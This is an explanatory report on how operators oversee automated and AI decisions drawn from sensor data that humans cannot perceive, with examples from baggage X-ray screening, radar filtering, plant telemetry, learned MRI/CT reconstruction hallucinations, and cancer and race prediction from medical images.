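# Overseeing AI decisions based on sensor data that humans cannot perceive

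## What it means to oversee a decision whose inputs nobody can see

Many machines measure things that human senses cannot register, such as radio echoes, the absorption of X-rays, or ground movements too small to feel. Software increasingly interprets those measurements. In most safety-critical uses a person, the operator, must then accept the software's output, reject it or act on it. The operator may be a radiologist, a baggage screener, a member of a radar crew or the controller of a chemical plant. All of them see a rendering, which is a picture, trace, symbol or number that other software has made from the measurements, because they cannot look at the evidence itself.

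An airport screener sees two X-ray views of a cabin bag, taken about 90 degrees apart, with a red frame around a laptop. The frame comes from an explosives detection system, software that marks areas where there might be explosive material. The laptop looks ordinary to the screener, who at many airports has 15 seconds to pass the bag or stop it. In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) gave this task to 100 professional screeners in a simulator.

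Looking harder at an X-ray image may not settle whether it shows an explosive. Screeners can learn to spot a complete bomb's power source, trigger, detonator and wires, but a bare lump of explosive has none of these parts. It often looks "like a harmless organic mass", according to *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), the newsletter of CASRA, a Swiss research centre for security screening. Comparing absorption at several X-ray energies gives a rough density and separates organic from inorganic matter, but it does not uniquely identify explosives, according to a National Academies Press text on the method.

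When a bag sets off an explosives alarm, European rules now rely mostly on a second measurement instead of a screener's judgment of an image. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) required airports to resolve every alarm "to the satisfaction of the screener". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) required them to resolve explosives alarms by screening the bag again with an additional method. Airports could keep the old procedure in some cases for machines installed before July 2023, unless the identity of an article was unclear.

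Five families of sensor raise the same difficulty:

- Radar sends out radio pulses and times their echoes, which gives an object's distance. A shift in the echo's frequency gives its speed towards or away from the antenna. Air traffic controllers and air defence crews act on the result.
- Hyperspectral cameras record the light from each point of a scene in dozens or hundreds of narrow wavelength bands, many of them outside human vision. Geologists, crop scientists and gas-leak inspectors use them.
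- Seismometers record ground motion. Duty seismologists act on it, as do railways that brake trains on an earthquake warning and analysts who look for secret nuclear tests.
- Medical scanners measure the absorption of X-rays, the radio signals of hydrogen nuclei in a magnetic field, or echoes of ultrasound. Radiologists and the treating doctors act on the images. Baggage scanners use the same X-ray principle.
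- Industrial sensors measure pressure, temperature, flow or vibration, and report to a plant controller who may be nowhere near the pipe.

### Readable renderings, hidden patterns and too much data

"Invisible" covers three different situations, and what an operator can contribute depends heavily on which of them holds.

Sometimes people cannot perceive what a sensor measures, but a trained person can interpret an image made from the data. A radiologist can see a fracture in an X-ray image, and a baggage screener can see a gun in a scanned suitcase. Oversight in these cases is close to ordinary double-checking, because the operator can form an opinion before looking at the software's output and can disagree with it for reasons that a colleague could verify.

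Sometimes sensor data can be rendered as an image, but even experts cannot see the decisive pattern in it, as when a model picks up signs of cancer in a scan that radiologists read as clear. The bare explosive comes close to this. European rules require the detection of explosives to be "independent of the shape, position or orientation" of the material, whereas much of a screener's skill lies in recognising shapes. The software and the screener therefore look for different properties, and a screener who sees nothing odd inside the software's red frame has learned little about whether the alarm is correct. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out the irony that organisations adopt these systems hoping to outperform human experts, then appoint the same experts to supervise them.

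In the remaining situation, there is too much data, or it arrives too fast, for people to examine. A person could read any one trace from a seismic network, but not thousands of them around the clock, and an earthquake warning may be useful for only a few seconds. The operator therefore sees only the data that software selects, and nobody sees what it leaves out.

Procedure can also keep people from seeing data they could perceive. The 2015 European rules already let airports choose between a screener and "auto clear" software to examine each cabin-bag image. In April 2026, the trade outlet SecurityWorldMarket reported in *Smiths receives civil aviation approval for AI baggage screening* that a scanner manufacturer had won European certification for software that detects prohibited items, which opens the way to "alarm-only" screening. Screeners may then never see a legible image of a bag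 because the software raised no alarm.

### From the sensor to the action

There are six steps between the physical world and the consequences of an AI's decision, and a supervisor could in principle check something at each one.

| Step | At the checkpoint | What someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Detectors record how much X-ray energy gets through the bag | Calibration, using an object of known density; faulty or blocked detectors |
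| Processing | Software converts the readings into estimates of density and material | What the conversion discards; whether the same readings always give the same estimates |
| Model output | Detection software compares the estimates with a criterion and raises an alarm or stays silent | Error rates on bags whose contents the testers know |
| Display | The screen shows a coloured image and a red frame | Whether the picture contains the information that triggered the alarm |
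| Human decision | The screener passes or stops the bag | Time, workload, and how often the screener overrules a correct alarm |
| Outcome | Staff search the bag, or it goes on board | What was really in it |

The screener has access to very little besides the display and the decision. A fault further up the chain may not show on the screen, because a badly calibrated detector can still produce a crisp image. Other people have to check those earlier steps, usually over many cases and not while a passenger waits. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of software that flags bleeding on head CT scans. A radiologist corrects the report on one patient in real time. A senior radiologist audits decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, the gradual change in a model's accuracy as patients or equipment change. Reviewing a thousand scans may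 reveal a change in accuracy that nobody could notice on a single scan.

Sterz and colleagues give four conditions that the screener would have to meet to count as overseeing anything. The person needs causal power (an action that averts the harm), self-control (the ability to carry it out), fitting intentions, and epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation). The screener has a button that stops the bag and presumably wants to stop bombs, so the condition most in doubt is epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues allow a person to be ignorant of some aspects of the situation, provided that they know enough to recognise the risk and choose the action that reduces it.

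A screener who cannot tell explosive from food on the screen could still act well by knowing how often alarms of this kind are right and that a swab test for explosive traces is available down the hall. Neither fact is in the image, so someone must already have measured the alarms' accuracy and paid for the swab test.

### How often an alarm is right

The measurement starts from ground truth, which is what was really there, established independently of the system under test, for example by opening the bag or by biopsy. A tester can then work out the detector's hit rate and false alarm rate. The hit rate is the share of real targets that it flags (medicine calls this sensitivity, machine learning calls it recall). The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, or one minus specificity. Both measures also apply to a person. Raising the hit rate usually raises the false alarm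 rate too, because a more sensitive alarm threshold flags more harmless objects as well as more targets. CASRA notes that designers usually prioritize avoiding misses and accept extra false alarms as a result.

Neither number answers the question that the operator actually faces, which is how likely a target is now that the alarm has gone off. That also depends on prevalence, the share of all cases that contain a real target. The answer is the positive predictive value, or PPV, the share of alarms that are correct. With h for the hit rate, f for the false alarm rate and p for the prevalence,

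PPV = hp / (hp + f(1 − p)).

hp is the share of all cases that contain a target and raise an alarm, and f(1 − p) is the share that are harmless but raise an alarm.

Suppose 1,000 bags pass through a scanner and 10 contain explosives, so the prevalence p is 0.01. The detector has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%, so it flags 9 of the 10 dangerous bags and 99 of the 990 harmless ones. Only 9 of the 108 alarms are correct, a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 8%, even though the detector classifies 90% of all bags correctly.

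When targets are rare, the positive predictive value (PPV), or the share of alarms that are correct, depends mostly on how often the detector flags harmless cases. A perfect hit rate would raise PPV to only about 9%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 48%.

CASRA puts explosives at 1–2% of the images that a screener sees, but those are simulated ones that airports insert as tests. Real explosives are rarer. If one bag in a million held a real bomb, the same detector would be right in about nine of every million alarms.

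By contrast, 892 bags in the example raise no alarm and only one of them contains explosives, so an operator who assumes that a bag without an alarm is free of explosives will be right 99.9% of the time. Huegli and colleagues describe how operators can begin to ignore alarms after many false ones, and can stop looking for misses when they almost never encounter one. Relying too much on the absence of an alarm is a form of automation bias, which means using a system's output in place of one's own examination of the evidence. Sterz and colleagues quote an older definition, in which automated output serves "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

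Neglect is easiest to identify when the operator can read the rendered sensor data. A radiologist who skips the scan because the software found nothing has neglected evidence they could have read. When the operator cannot see the pattern, it is harder to say what they neglected. Accepting the output may be the best available policy, and overruling it because the picture looks clean may be a mistake. The operator can still neglect evidence from outside the picture, such as the patient's history, a reading from another instrument or the detector's past record.

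That record is predictably incomplete. If staff search every bag that raises an alarm, they can calculate the PPV from the checkpoint's log, but not the hit rate, because nobody opens the bags that raise no alarm.

### What older automation can and cannot show

Much of what investigators know about people supervising sensor systems comes from accidents with rule-based automation. An engineer wrote the condition for each output of those systems, such as sounding an alarm if the pressure stays above a set value for ten seconds. Developers of a learned model instead supply examples, often with the right answers attached, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, sometimes many millions of them, until its outputs fit the examples well enough. Nobody writes the conditions for the model's outputs, and often nobody can state them after training.

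The older accidents are still evidence about supervision, because operators then were in much the same position as people overseeing AI now. They get a symbol or a tone, have little or no access to the raw data, have a short time to act, and remember earlier false alarms. The arithmetic of rare targets is also the same. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, Tim Miller and Liz Sonenberg review studies of imperfect automation and conclude that many supposedly new problems of overseeing AI are "not so new at all". In the baggage simulation, for example, X-ray specialists placed the red frames by hand to give a chosen hit rate and false alarm rate, so the screeners' responses are informative about alarms of that quality whatever generates them.

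The old cases don't show how learned models go wrong. After an accident with rule-based software, investigators can usually read the rule, replay the inputs and find the condition that failed. A learned model may fail on an input that looks ordinary, perhaps because it relied on a shortcut, a feature that happened to predict the right answer in the training data for a reason unrelated to the target. Investigators can rarely work out why it failed by reading its internal numbers. Gaube and colleagues also list drift and opacity among the features that make today's systems harder to oversee than their predecessors. Retraining can also move a model's weak spots after an operator has spent a year learning them.

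Accident reports on both kinds of software are also limited because they cover only the days when supervision failed. Few people write up the days when an operator noticed an error and corrected it, although Sterz and colleagues cite research in which operators did so. Accident reports can therefore show how supervision breaks down, sometimes minute by minute, but not how often. Estimating how often it does takes experiments or field trials in which someone knows the ground truth for every case, including those that raised no alarm.

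## How sensor data are turned into something a person can look at

The software that turns measurements into a rendering discards some data and adds some details that no sensor measured. For radar, satellite images and plant instruments, the software mostly follows rules that engineers wrote. In MRI and CT scanners, learned models now do part of the processing.

### From a radar echo to a symbol

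A surveillance radar divides its surroundings into cells, each a small span of distance and direction, and measures the power that comes back from each one. Most cells contain only receiver noise or clutter (echoes from rain, waves and hills). Early radar crews watched the echoes and picked out aircraft by eye. On most modern sets, the display shows only the cells that software has classified as containing a target.

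A fixed threshold would work badly, because a single rain shower could fill the screen with false targets. Radars therefore use a constant-false-alarm-rate threshold, which rises and falls with the noise. The software takes the average power in N neighbouring cells and declares a target if the cell under test exceeds a times that average. For ordinary receiver noise, whose power follows an exponential distribution, the probability P that an empty cell passes the test is

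P = (1 + a/N)^(−N), which gives a = N(P^(−1/N) − 1).

With 16 neighbours and a P of one in a million, the multiplier a is about 21.9. In each rotation, a radar that tests a million cells would then show about one false target. If the exact noise level were known, a multiplier of 13.8 would be enough. It has to be higher because the noise is estimated from only 16 cells.

An aircraft whose echo is 18 times the average noise leaves no mark on the screen, so its cell looks empty to the operator. Two aircraft can also hide each other. If their echoes are equally strong and each falls among the other's 16 neighbours, each echo raises the other's threshold by 1.37 times its own power, so neither aircraft appears, however strong the echoes are. To prevent this, many designers leave the strongest neighbours out of the average and accept some loss of sensitivity elsewhere.

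A second program, the tracker, links detections from successive rotations into a track and discards those that fit no plausible path. It then draws a symbol with a speed and a heading, and other software may classify the track. If an aircraft produces no detection on one rotation, many trackers move the symbol to the aircraft's predicted position, so the position the operator sees may not come from a current detection.

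People also set filters on what reaches the screen. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed North America, the commander of the joint US and Canadian air defence organisation NORAD, General Glen VanHerck, described these filters to reporters. He said that radars have "velocity gates" that remove slow clutter, and that NORAD had adjusted some of them to see smaller objects, DefenseScoop reported. The change was one reason for the run of unidentified objects detected afterwards. According to FlightGlobal, other filters use size and altitude to keep wildlife and clouds from raising alerts.

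Scott Clancy, a retired Canadian general, defended filtering in PBS's *U.S. reveals new details about flying objects and decision to shoot them down*. He said that unfiltered data can overwhelm operators, so they remove whatever does not fit the threats they expect. No one ranked a slow, high-altitude balloon among the main threats. Martinez and Seyler (2023) reported in *Chinese surveillance balloons during Trump, early Biden admin not spotted by NORAD* that NORAD had failed to spot earlier Chinese balloons at the time, but this does not prove that a filter hid them.

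### Three colours for 280 bands

EMIT, a NASA instrument on the International Space Station, measures reflected sunlight in 285 bands between about 380 and 2,500 nanometres. Humans cannot see light beyond about 700 nanometres. Each pixel is a list of 285 numbers, but a screen can show only three, for the brightness of red, green and blue. Usually, someone picks three bands and assigns one to each screen colour to make a false-colour composite, so the other 282 bands have no effect on the picture.

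Two materials look identical in a composite if they reflect equally in the three chosen bands, even if they differ in the others. Kaolinite, a clay, and calcite, the main mineral in limestone, are both whitish, so a composite of visible bands may show them in the same pale tone. Kaolinite absorbs light near 2,200 nanometres and calcite near 2,340, so a composite that includes those two wavelengths separates them, but it will make some other pair of materials look identical. Software can instead combine all the bands into three weighted sums, but some different spectra will still give the same three sums, whatever the weights.

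The picture also depends on assumptions made during processing. Software first subtracts the estimated effect of haze and water vapour, and a wrong estimate changes the apparent colour of the ground. It then usually stretches the contrast to suit each scene, so the same orange can stand for different values in two pictures taken a week apart.

An analyst can click on a pixel to plot its whole spectrum, but only for one pixel at a time among a million or more. Detection software uses the full spectrum of every pixel. To find methane, it scores each pixel against the gas's absorption pattern, a method called a matched filter, and overlays the high scores on an ordinary photograph. The analyst can see where the software found methane, but the gas itself is not visible in the photograph.

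### Telemetry that looks like raw data

Rules have usually removed some of the readings that remote instruments send to a control room, often in several rounds, before the controller sees them. The remaining readings look unprocessed because they appear on the screen as a number or a moving line.

The first step is to sample the sensor's signal. If the system reads a pressure sensor once a second, it will probably miss a spike that lasts a tenth of a second. A fast vibration can also look like a slow one. For example, a 9 Hz oscillation read ten times a second gives exactly the same readings as a 1 Hz oscillation would.

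To save bandwidth, a transmitter may send a new value only when it differs from the last one sent by more than a set amount, called the dead band. With a dead band of 0.5 bar and a last reported value of 44.8 bar, the screen stays at 44.8 while the pressure is anywhere between 44.3 and 45.3. A flat line may therefore mean that the pressure is steady, that it is drifting slowly inside the band, or that the transmitter has failed.

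The plant's archive often compresses the readings again. In a common method called swinging-door compression, software drops any reading that lies within a set tolerance of a straight line between the readings it keeps, and the trend display later joins the kept points. The display can therefore show a straight line where the original readings had a ripple that was the first sign of a sticking valve. Someone who investigates an accident later will see the same line, because the archive no longer holds the dropped readings.

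Alarm limits reduce the remaining data to a yes or a no. An alarm set at 45 bar with a ten-second delay does not sound if the pressure stays at 50 bar for only nine seconds. If the software tests the transmitted value instead of the sensor's own reading, the dead band can also prevent an alarm, because the pressure could be 45.2 bar while the screen shows 44.8.

Engineers can look up all of these settings, and a controller who knows them can work out what a flat line might not show. Both steps are harder with a medical image made by a learned model.

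### More unknowns than measurements

Each reading from an MRI scanner is one component of the image's Fourier transform, which describes the image as a sum of wave patterns, some coarse and some fine. A CT scanner's readings give the X-ray absorption along many lines through the body. In both machines the recorded data y depend on the image x through

y = Ax + noise,

where the matrix A describes the physics of the scanner. Software has to work backwards from y to x.

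A full set of MRI data takes a long time to collect. The hardware fixes how fast the scanner can record lines of data, so the main way to shorten a scan is to record fewer lines, as Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues (2020) explain in *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction*. A scan accelerated fourfold records about a quarter of the lines. In CT, the reason to record less data is to expose patients to less radiation.

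With too few measurements, many images fit the data. If we know only that two pixels add up to 10, they could be 5 and 5 or 9 and 1. More generally, the scanner would record the same y with or without any detail d for which Ad = 0. The set of all such details is the null space, or kernel, of A. A detail that changes y by less than the noise is also practically invisible.

Choosing among the images that fit the data therefore requires some further criterion. Older methods use a preference written by hand. Compressed sensing, for example, favours images that can be described with few numbers. When the preference is wrong, the image often has visible flaws. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) lists over-smoothing and the fading of fine structures as typical visible losses.

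Learned reconstruction uses examples instead of a written preference. Developers take complete scans, delete most of the measurements, and train a network to reproduce the full image from the rest. Many designs also check the result against the measurements the scanner did take, but this cannot catch errors in the null space, because they do not change those measurements. The network fills in this missing information based on what usually appeared in similar places in the training scans. This often works well because most brains are similar, but it is less reliable for a patient with an unusual feature, which may be the reason for the scan.

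Researchers call the resulting errors hallucinations, whether the software invents a structure or erases a real one. Doctors can usually recognise older kinds of error, such as the streaks around a metal implant, but hallucinations can be harder to spot. In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, Kc, Zeng and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (2026) describe an experimental network that sharpened CT images and turned one continuous loop of bowel into two. Both versions looked like anatomy, and only a comparison with the original image revealed the error.

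### Unstable networks and the 2020 challenge

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019) gave the first broad warning in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, published in a journal in 2020. They ran six MRI and CT networks through three tests.

For the first test, an algorithm searched for a tiny change to the image or the measurements that would alter the reconstruction as much as possible. A change too faint to see added false features to the reconstruction from Deep MRI, a network that worked from a third of the usual MRI data, and a clinician could not easily dismiss those features as physically impossible. With another MRI network, a small heart shape that the researchers had drawn on a brain scan gradually disappeared from the reconstruction as the change grew.

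The researchers then added playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT" to scans, as stand-ins for small tumours. A CT network trained only on pictures of ellipses lost all of them. Deep MRI had done badly on the first test, but it reproduced them clearly, even though its training images contained no letters or symbols. In the last test, three networks produced worse images when they received more measurements than in training. A conventional method stayed stable on the same disturbed data, which suggests that the networks caused the instability.

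One objection to the first test is that a search algorithm made the disturbances, and a scanner would not produce them. Haller, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *The current status of AI-accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*, call such tailored noise "vanishingly unlikely" in real life and point to other studies in which learned reconstruction performed well. Antun and colleagues also acknowledged that the resulting errors might be rare. However, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, found that recent generative models, like the six earlier networks, are highly susceptible to small disturbances that resemble random noise.

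*The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) also gives a mathematical reason to expect reconstruction errors. Scans of two patients, one with a small lesion and one without, can yield almost the same measurements. A network that reconstructs both correctly must produce clearly different pictures from nearly identical data, so a little noise can make it add a lesion or remove one. If the network is stable enough that noise cannot do this, it produces nearly the same picture for both patients and is wrong about one of them. The argument applies to any reconstruction method, learned or not, but it does not establish how often such pairs occur among real patients.

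In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, some reconstructed images contained invented structure even though nobody had deliberately disturbed the data. The organisers gave research groups brain scans with three-quarters or seven-eighths of the measurements removed, and held back the complete data for 894 scans as ground truth. Eight groups submitted 19 entries. The organisers used a similarity score to choose the finalists, and six radiologists then compared the finalists' images with the complete scans.

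One entry contained a false blood vessel, possibly because surgical staples had distorted the signal. Another contained a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft. Some networks had turned an abnormality into something normal, such as a vessel or one of the brain's folds. These images had high similarity scores because a few false pixels barely affect an average over a whole image. The score was still a fair guide to overall quality, since in 16 of 18 cases the finalist with the highest score also got the radiologists' best rating. Several radiologists said that none of the images at eightfold acceleration would be acceptable.

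The challenge also tested networks on scanners from manufacturers absent from the training data. Many networks performed poorly on General Electric's files, largely because those files lacked some extra samples that Siemens and Philips files contain, a difference unrelated to the patients.

### Finding what the software made up

In 2020, Muckley and colleagues knew of no automated way to measure hallucinations. Several now exist, and they differ mainly in whether they need ground truth.

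The method of Kc and colleagues requires a fully sampled reference image. Their software cuts the reconstructed image and the reference into small patches, then measures how well each pair agrees on coarse, medium and fine detail. It flags a patch if the agreement breaks down at too coarse a level. Working in patches keeps the rest of the image from masking a small error. The researchers set the cut-off for flagging using hallucinations that they had marked with advice from a medical officer.

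They tested the software on the network that had divided the bowel, using 188 images from one patient. It flagged 3.7% of patches when the images had the same smooth texture as the training data, and 6.5% when the texture was sharper. These figures depend on the chosen cut-off, and the network was experimental, so they are not error rates for hospital scanners. The software also missed some false patches, though it caught several of them in neighbouring slices. Developers can use this test before release, but a hospital cannot run it on a patient who has had only the fast scan.

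In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) test whether a detail would have affected a scanner's measurements, which they can do without a reference image. They take a feature from one brain scan, paste it into another, and adjust it until it barely changes the simulated measurements. If the result still looks like a real brain, the measurements cannot show whether the feature is there.

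At eightfold acceleration, some blood vessels and a cyst of the pineal gland passed this test. The network's reconstruction showed no sign of the pasted cyst, so a patient who had such a cyst would have received an image without it. A larger mass left a clear trace in the measurements, and no reconstruction consistent with the measurements could have invented it. A radiologist can therefore use the method to learn which details to trust, but someone has to choose each detail to test and judge whether the altered brain looks realistic. The researchers hoped to automate the search, but among more than 16,500 brain slices they found no two whose measurements were close enough.

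A simpler experiment in the same paper separates the effect of missing information from that of a badly trained network. The researchers trained networks to sharpen blurred handwritten digits, leaving every 1, 3 and 4 out of the training set. Without noise, the network restored the first 100 test digits almost perfectly, including the digits it had not been trained on. When the blurred images contained noise, the restored images showed invented shapes, including a 4 turned into a convincing 9, and these became more common as the noise grew.

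*CHEM* (Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical method to estimate which regions of an image are prone to hallucination. A map of these regions could show a reader where to be careful, but not what was really there.

### What scanners do now

Canon, GE, Philips, Siemens and United Imaging all sell learned reconstruction for MRI, according to *Recent trends in scientific research in chest radiology*. Haller and colleagues report that the products typically make scans two to four times faster, well below the speedups at which researchers have produced the most striking failures. They judge that hallucinations are "probably rare" at the recommended settings but have been poorly studied.

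Haller and colleagues collected 93 studies of certified products. Of these, 94% assessed how good the images looked, but only 29% clearly examined small lesions, the things most likely to vanish. In one study of 33 patients, the accelerated scans missed five of 94 brain metastases, although the study used an uncommon scanning protocol.

Other evidence is mixed. *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* (2025) compared learned and conventional MRI of the head and spine and found no clear case of hidden disease, but it did find vertical bands that appeared only in the learned images. Some staff at the hospital preferred to keep certain conventional sequences alongside the fast ones. Hakim and colleagues, quoted by Iagaru and colleagues, studied Siemens's Deep Resolve Boost and found good or fair image quality in 94.5% of cases, but new artifacts in 84.8% of the accelerated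 sequences. Artifact is a broad term, and most of these were presumably harmless, but in two patients they could have been mistaken for disease until other images ruled it out.

Processing can also cause subtler errors than a whole false structure. In prostate MRI, excessive smoothing can imitate the smudged look of a tumour, as *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* explains. In CT at very low doses, small faint lesions may become harder to see even as the usual measures of noise improve, according to *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. A buyer who compared scanners by noise alone could therefore choose one that makes these lesions harder to see.

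### Why a clean image is weak evidence

When learned software reconstructs a scan, a tumour detector and a radiologist who checks it by looking at the scan both rely on the same image, so the radiologist's opinion is not fully independent. A false lesion added by the software can trigger the detector and convince the radiologist, while a real lesion it erases is missing for both. A sharp, noise-free image doesn't show that the reconstruction is accurate, because developers train the software to produce images that look like that.

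Subtler changes in the images also affect measurements made from them. Developers used conventional scans to build and certify most of the software that measures brain volume or finds lesions. In a study of multiple sclerosis that Haller and colleagues cite, accelerated scans made the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, measure 4% larger on average and the whole brain 0.9% smaller. A healthy adult's brain shrinks by about 1% a year, so a change of scanner software could be mistaken for most of a year's ageing.

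Radiologists could best judge an enhanced image by comparing it with a conventional one, but the fast sequence has usually replaced the conventional scan. Some products work on finished images and let the radiologist see the version before enhancement. Products built into the scanner often don't give access even to their input data. Haller and colleagues suspect that the radiologist may still be held responsible for judging the software.

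A radiologist can still look for the suspect structure in neighbouring slices and in other types of MRI image. These come from separate measurements, so an error is less likely to appear in all of them, although similar software may have processed each one. A conventional scan is stronger evidence. Haller and colleagues show three successive examinations of one patient's brain. The first, a conventional scan, shows what are probably tiny metastases. They seem to have disappeared in the second, which was made with a commercial acceleration product, but are visible again in the third, another conventional scan.

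## Patterns that models find and experts cannot see

When a model reports something on a scan that no radiologist can see, looking at the scan again does little to show whether the model is right. REDMOD, software from the Mayo Clinic in the United States, estimates the risk of pancreatic cancer from CT scans that radiologists have already read as normal. Mukherjee and colleagues published its test results in the journal *Gut* in April 2026.

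The software outlines the pancreas on the scan and calculates 968 numbers, most of which describe the tissue's texture, meaning how brightness varies from one spot to the next. One could measure how often a bright pixel lies beside a dark one. A smooth organ and a mottled one can differ on that number even if their average brightness is the same. A selection procedure cut the 968 features to 40, keeping those that were closely related to later cancer and overlapped little with each other, according to The ASCO Post's *AI Model Enables Earlier Detection of Pancreatic Cancer on Routine CT Scans*. Nine in ten of those 40 came from wavelet-filtered copies of the scan, which separate fine detail from coarse. Statistical models then combine the 40 numbers into a risk score. Showing the numbers to a radiologist would not help much, because radiologists don't learn what wavelet values to expect from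 a healthy pancreas.

The researchers had scans from 219 patients who were diagnosed with pancreatic cancer between three months and about three years later, and from 1,243 who stayed free of it for at least three years. They trained the model, REDMOD, on 969 patients and tested it on the other 493. REDMOD flagged 46 of the 63 later cancers in the test set (73%) and wrongly flagged 81 of the 430 controls (19%). For half of the cancers it caught, the scan was taken at least 475 days (about 16 months) before diagnosis. Two abdominal radiologists who read the same scans without knowing the outcomes caught 39% of the cancers. On scans from more than two years before diagnosis, REDMOD caught 68% and the radiologists caught 23%, though few patients had scans that early.

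The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms. They correctly cleared 92.2% of healthy patients on average, against REDMOD's 81.1%, according to Live Science's *New AI model spots pancreatic cancer up to 3 years earlier*. Radiologists flagged patients later diagnosed with cancer about five times as often as healthy ones, and REDMOD about four times as often. Some of the model's advantage in hit rate comes from raising more alarms. A fairer comparison would adjust its threshold until it flagged only about 8% of healthy patients, as the radiologists did. The radiologists still caught 39% of the cancers, so some had left a faint visible trace.

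### Acting on an alarm with nothing to see

In the test set, 46 of REDMOD's 127 alarms (36%) were right. But one in eight patients in that set went on to develop cancer, a far higher rate than in any group that a hospital would screen. *Early Detection Initiative*, which describes a screening trial, cites retrospective studies in which 0.5% to 1% of people over 50 with newly developed diabetes were diagnosed with pancreatic cancer within three years.

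Suppose 10,000 people are scanned and 1% of them will develop the cancer. At the test set's rates, REDMOD would flag 73 of the 100 future patients and about 1,865 of the 9,900 others. Only about 4% of the people it flagged would develop the cancer. Those it didn't flag would have a risk of about 0.3%, compared with 1% for the whole group.

Doctors can improve these odds by scanning only people at higher risk, such as those with new diabetes and unexplained weight loss. Let's Win Pancreatic Cancer's *Could AI Help Detect the Pancreatic Cancers We Usually Miss?* (2026) describes a patient whose three-year risk might rise from 3% to between 12% and 15% after a flag. Based on the test set's rates, the risk after a flag would be about 11%. A risk of 15% requires the lower false alarm rate that REDMOD achieved on a public collection of 80 healthy scans.

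A radiologist who receives such an alarm can check that the software outlined the pancreas and not a neighbouring loop of bowel, and look up the patient's weight and blood sugar. A normal-looking pancreas doesn't refute the alarm, because the model is meant to find risk in pancreases that look normal. The remaining options are to watch the patient more closely or to use a different test, such as MRI, blood markers, or ultrasound from a probe passed down the throat. Ajit Goenka, the study's senior author, told GI & Hepatology News (*AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT*) that nobody has yet defined the follow-up steps for a flagged patient, whereas breast screening has set steps for borderline findings.

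Even a biopsy is hard to target without a visible lump. Mayo Clinic's *AI identifies pancreatic cancer years before diagnosis, offering potential for earlier treatment* (2026) reports that researchers are still studying whether the signal comes from the part of the pancreas where the tumour later appears. A negative follow-up test might not reassure the patient much, since a cancer too early to show on CT may also be too early for the other test to detect. The US Food and Drug Administration has not approved REDMOD, which remains a research tool.

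### Race in an X-ray

Models can also pick up information their developers never meant them to use. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) describes networks trained to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms. Radiologists generally believe such images contain no visible sign of race.

The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen member of a group a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. (REDMOD's AUC for later cancer was 0.82.) On chest X-rays from hospitals outside the training data, the models that predicted race had AUCs between 0.91 and 0.98.

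Gichoya and colleagues tested whether average differences between racial groups could explain this. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' recorded diseases gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together gave about 0.65. When the researchers clipped the brightest parts of the image to remove information about bone density, the AUC for Black patients was still about 0.95.

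They then degraded the images. A filter that kept only fine detail produced pictures that the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays, yet models still predicted race well from them. Models reached AUCs of 0.74 to 0.80 on noisy images and 0.64 to 0.72 on blurred ones, and did better than chance even on images of 4 by 4 pixels. In most cases, they did almost as well with one ninth of the picture as with the whole. Covering the areas that heat maps marked as important made the predictions worse, but the models could still predict race.

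Researchers still disagree about where the information comes from. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* examined heart ultrasound videos, where race prediction was less accurate and carried over poorly to other institutions. Its experiments suggested that the models were inferring race from other known differences between the patient groups. *RadDiff* (2026) attributes race prediction from chest X-rays largely to non-biological factors, such as differences in how staff take the images. A difference in exposure would affect the whole image, which would explain why models can predict race from a small patch. But Gichoya and colleagues found that prediction held up when they trained models on images from a single hospital or one type of equipment.

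A model that could infer race does not necessarily use it to diagnose disease. To test this, Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, trained a network to detect chest diseases, froze it, and measured how well a second model could predict race from the first network's internal numbers. The AUC was 0.64, so the disease model kept some information about race but much less than an X-ray contains. Cropping the images to a box around the lungs lowered the AUC at another hospital from 0.62 to 0.59 and barely affected diagnosis. Blacking out everything except the lungs lowered it to 0.57 but made diagnosis there noticeably worse.

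A model that ranks patients about equally well within each racial group can still raise false alarms more often in one group than in another if it uses the same alarm threshold for everyone. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models. In one hospital's data, no model showed a significant race difference in AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks patients, but 107 showed one in false alarm rate.

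### How shortcuts produce high scores

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists chest drains as a known shortcut. Doctors insert them to treat a collapsed lung, so a model can score well at diagnosing the condition by detecting the drain. It can then miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

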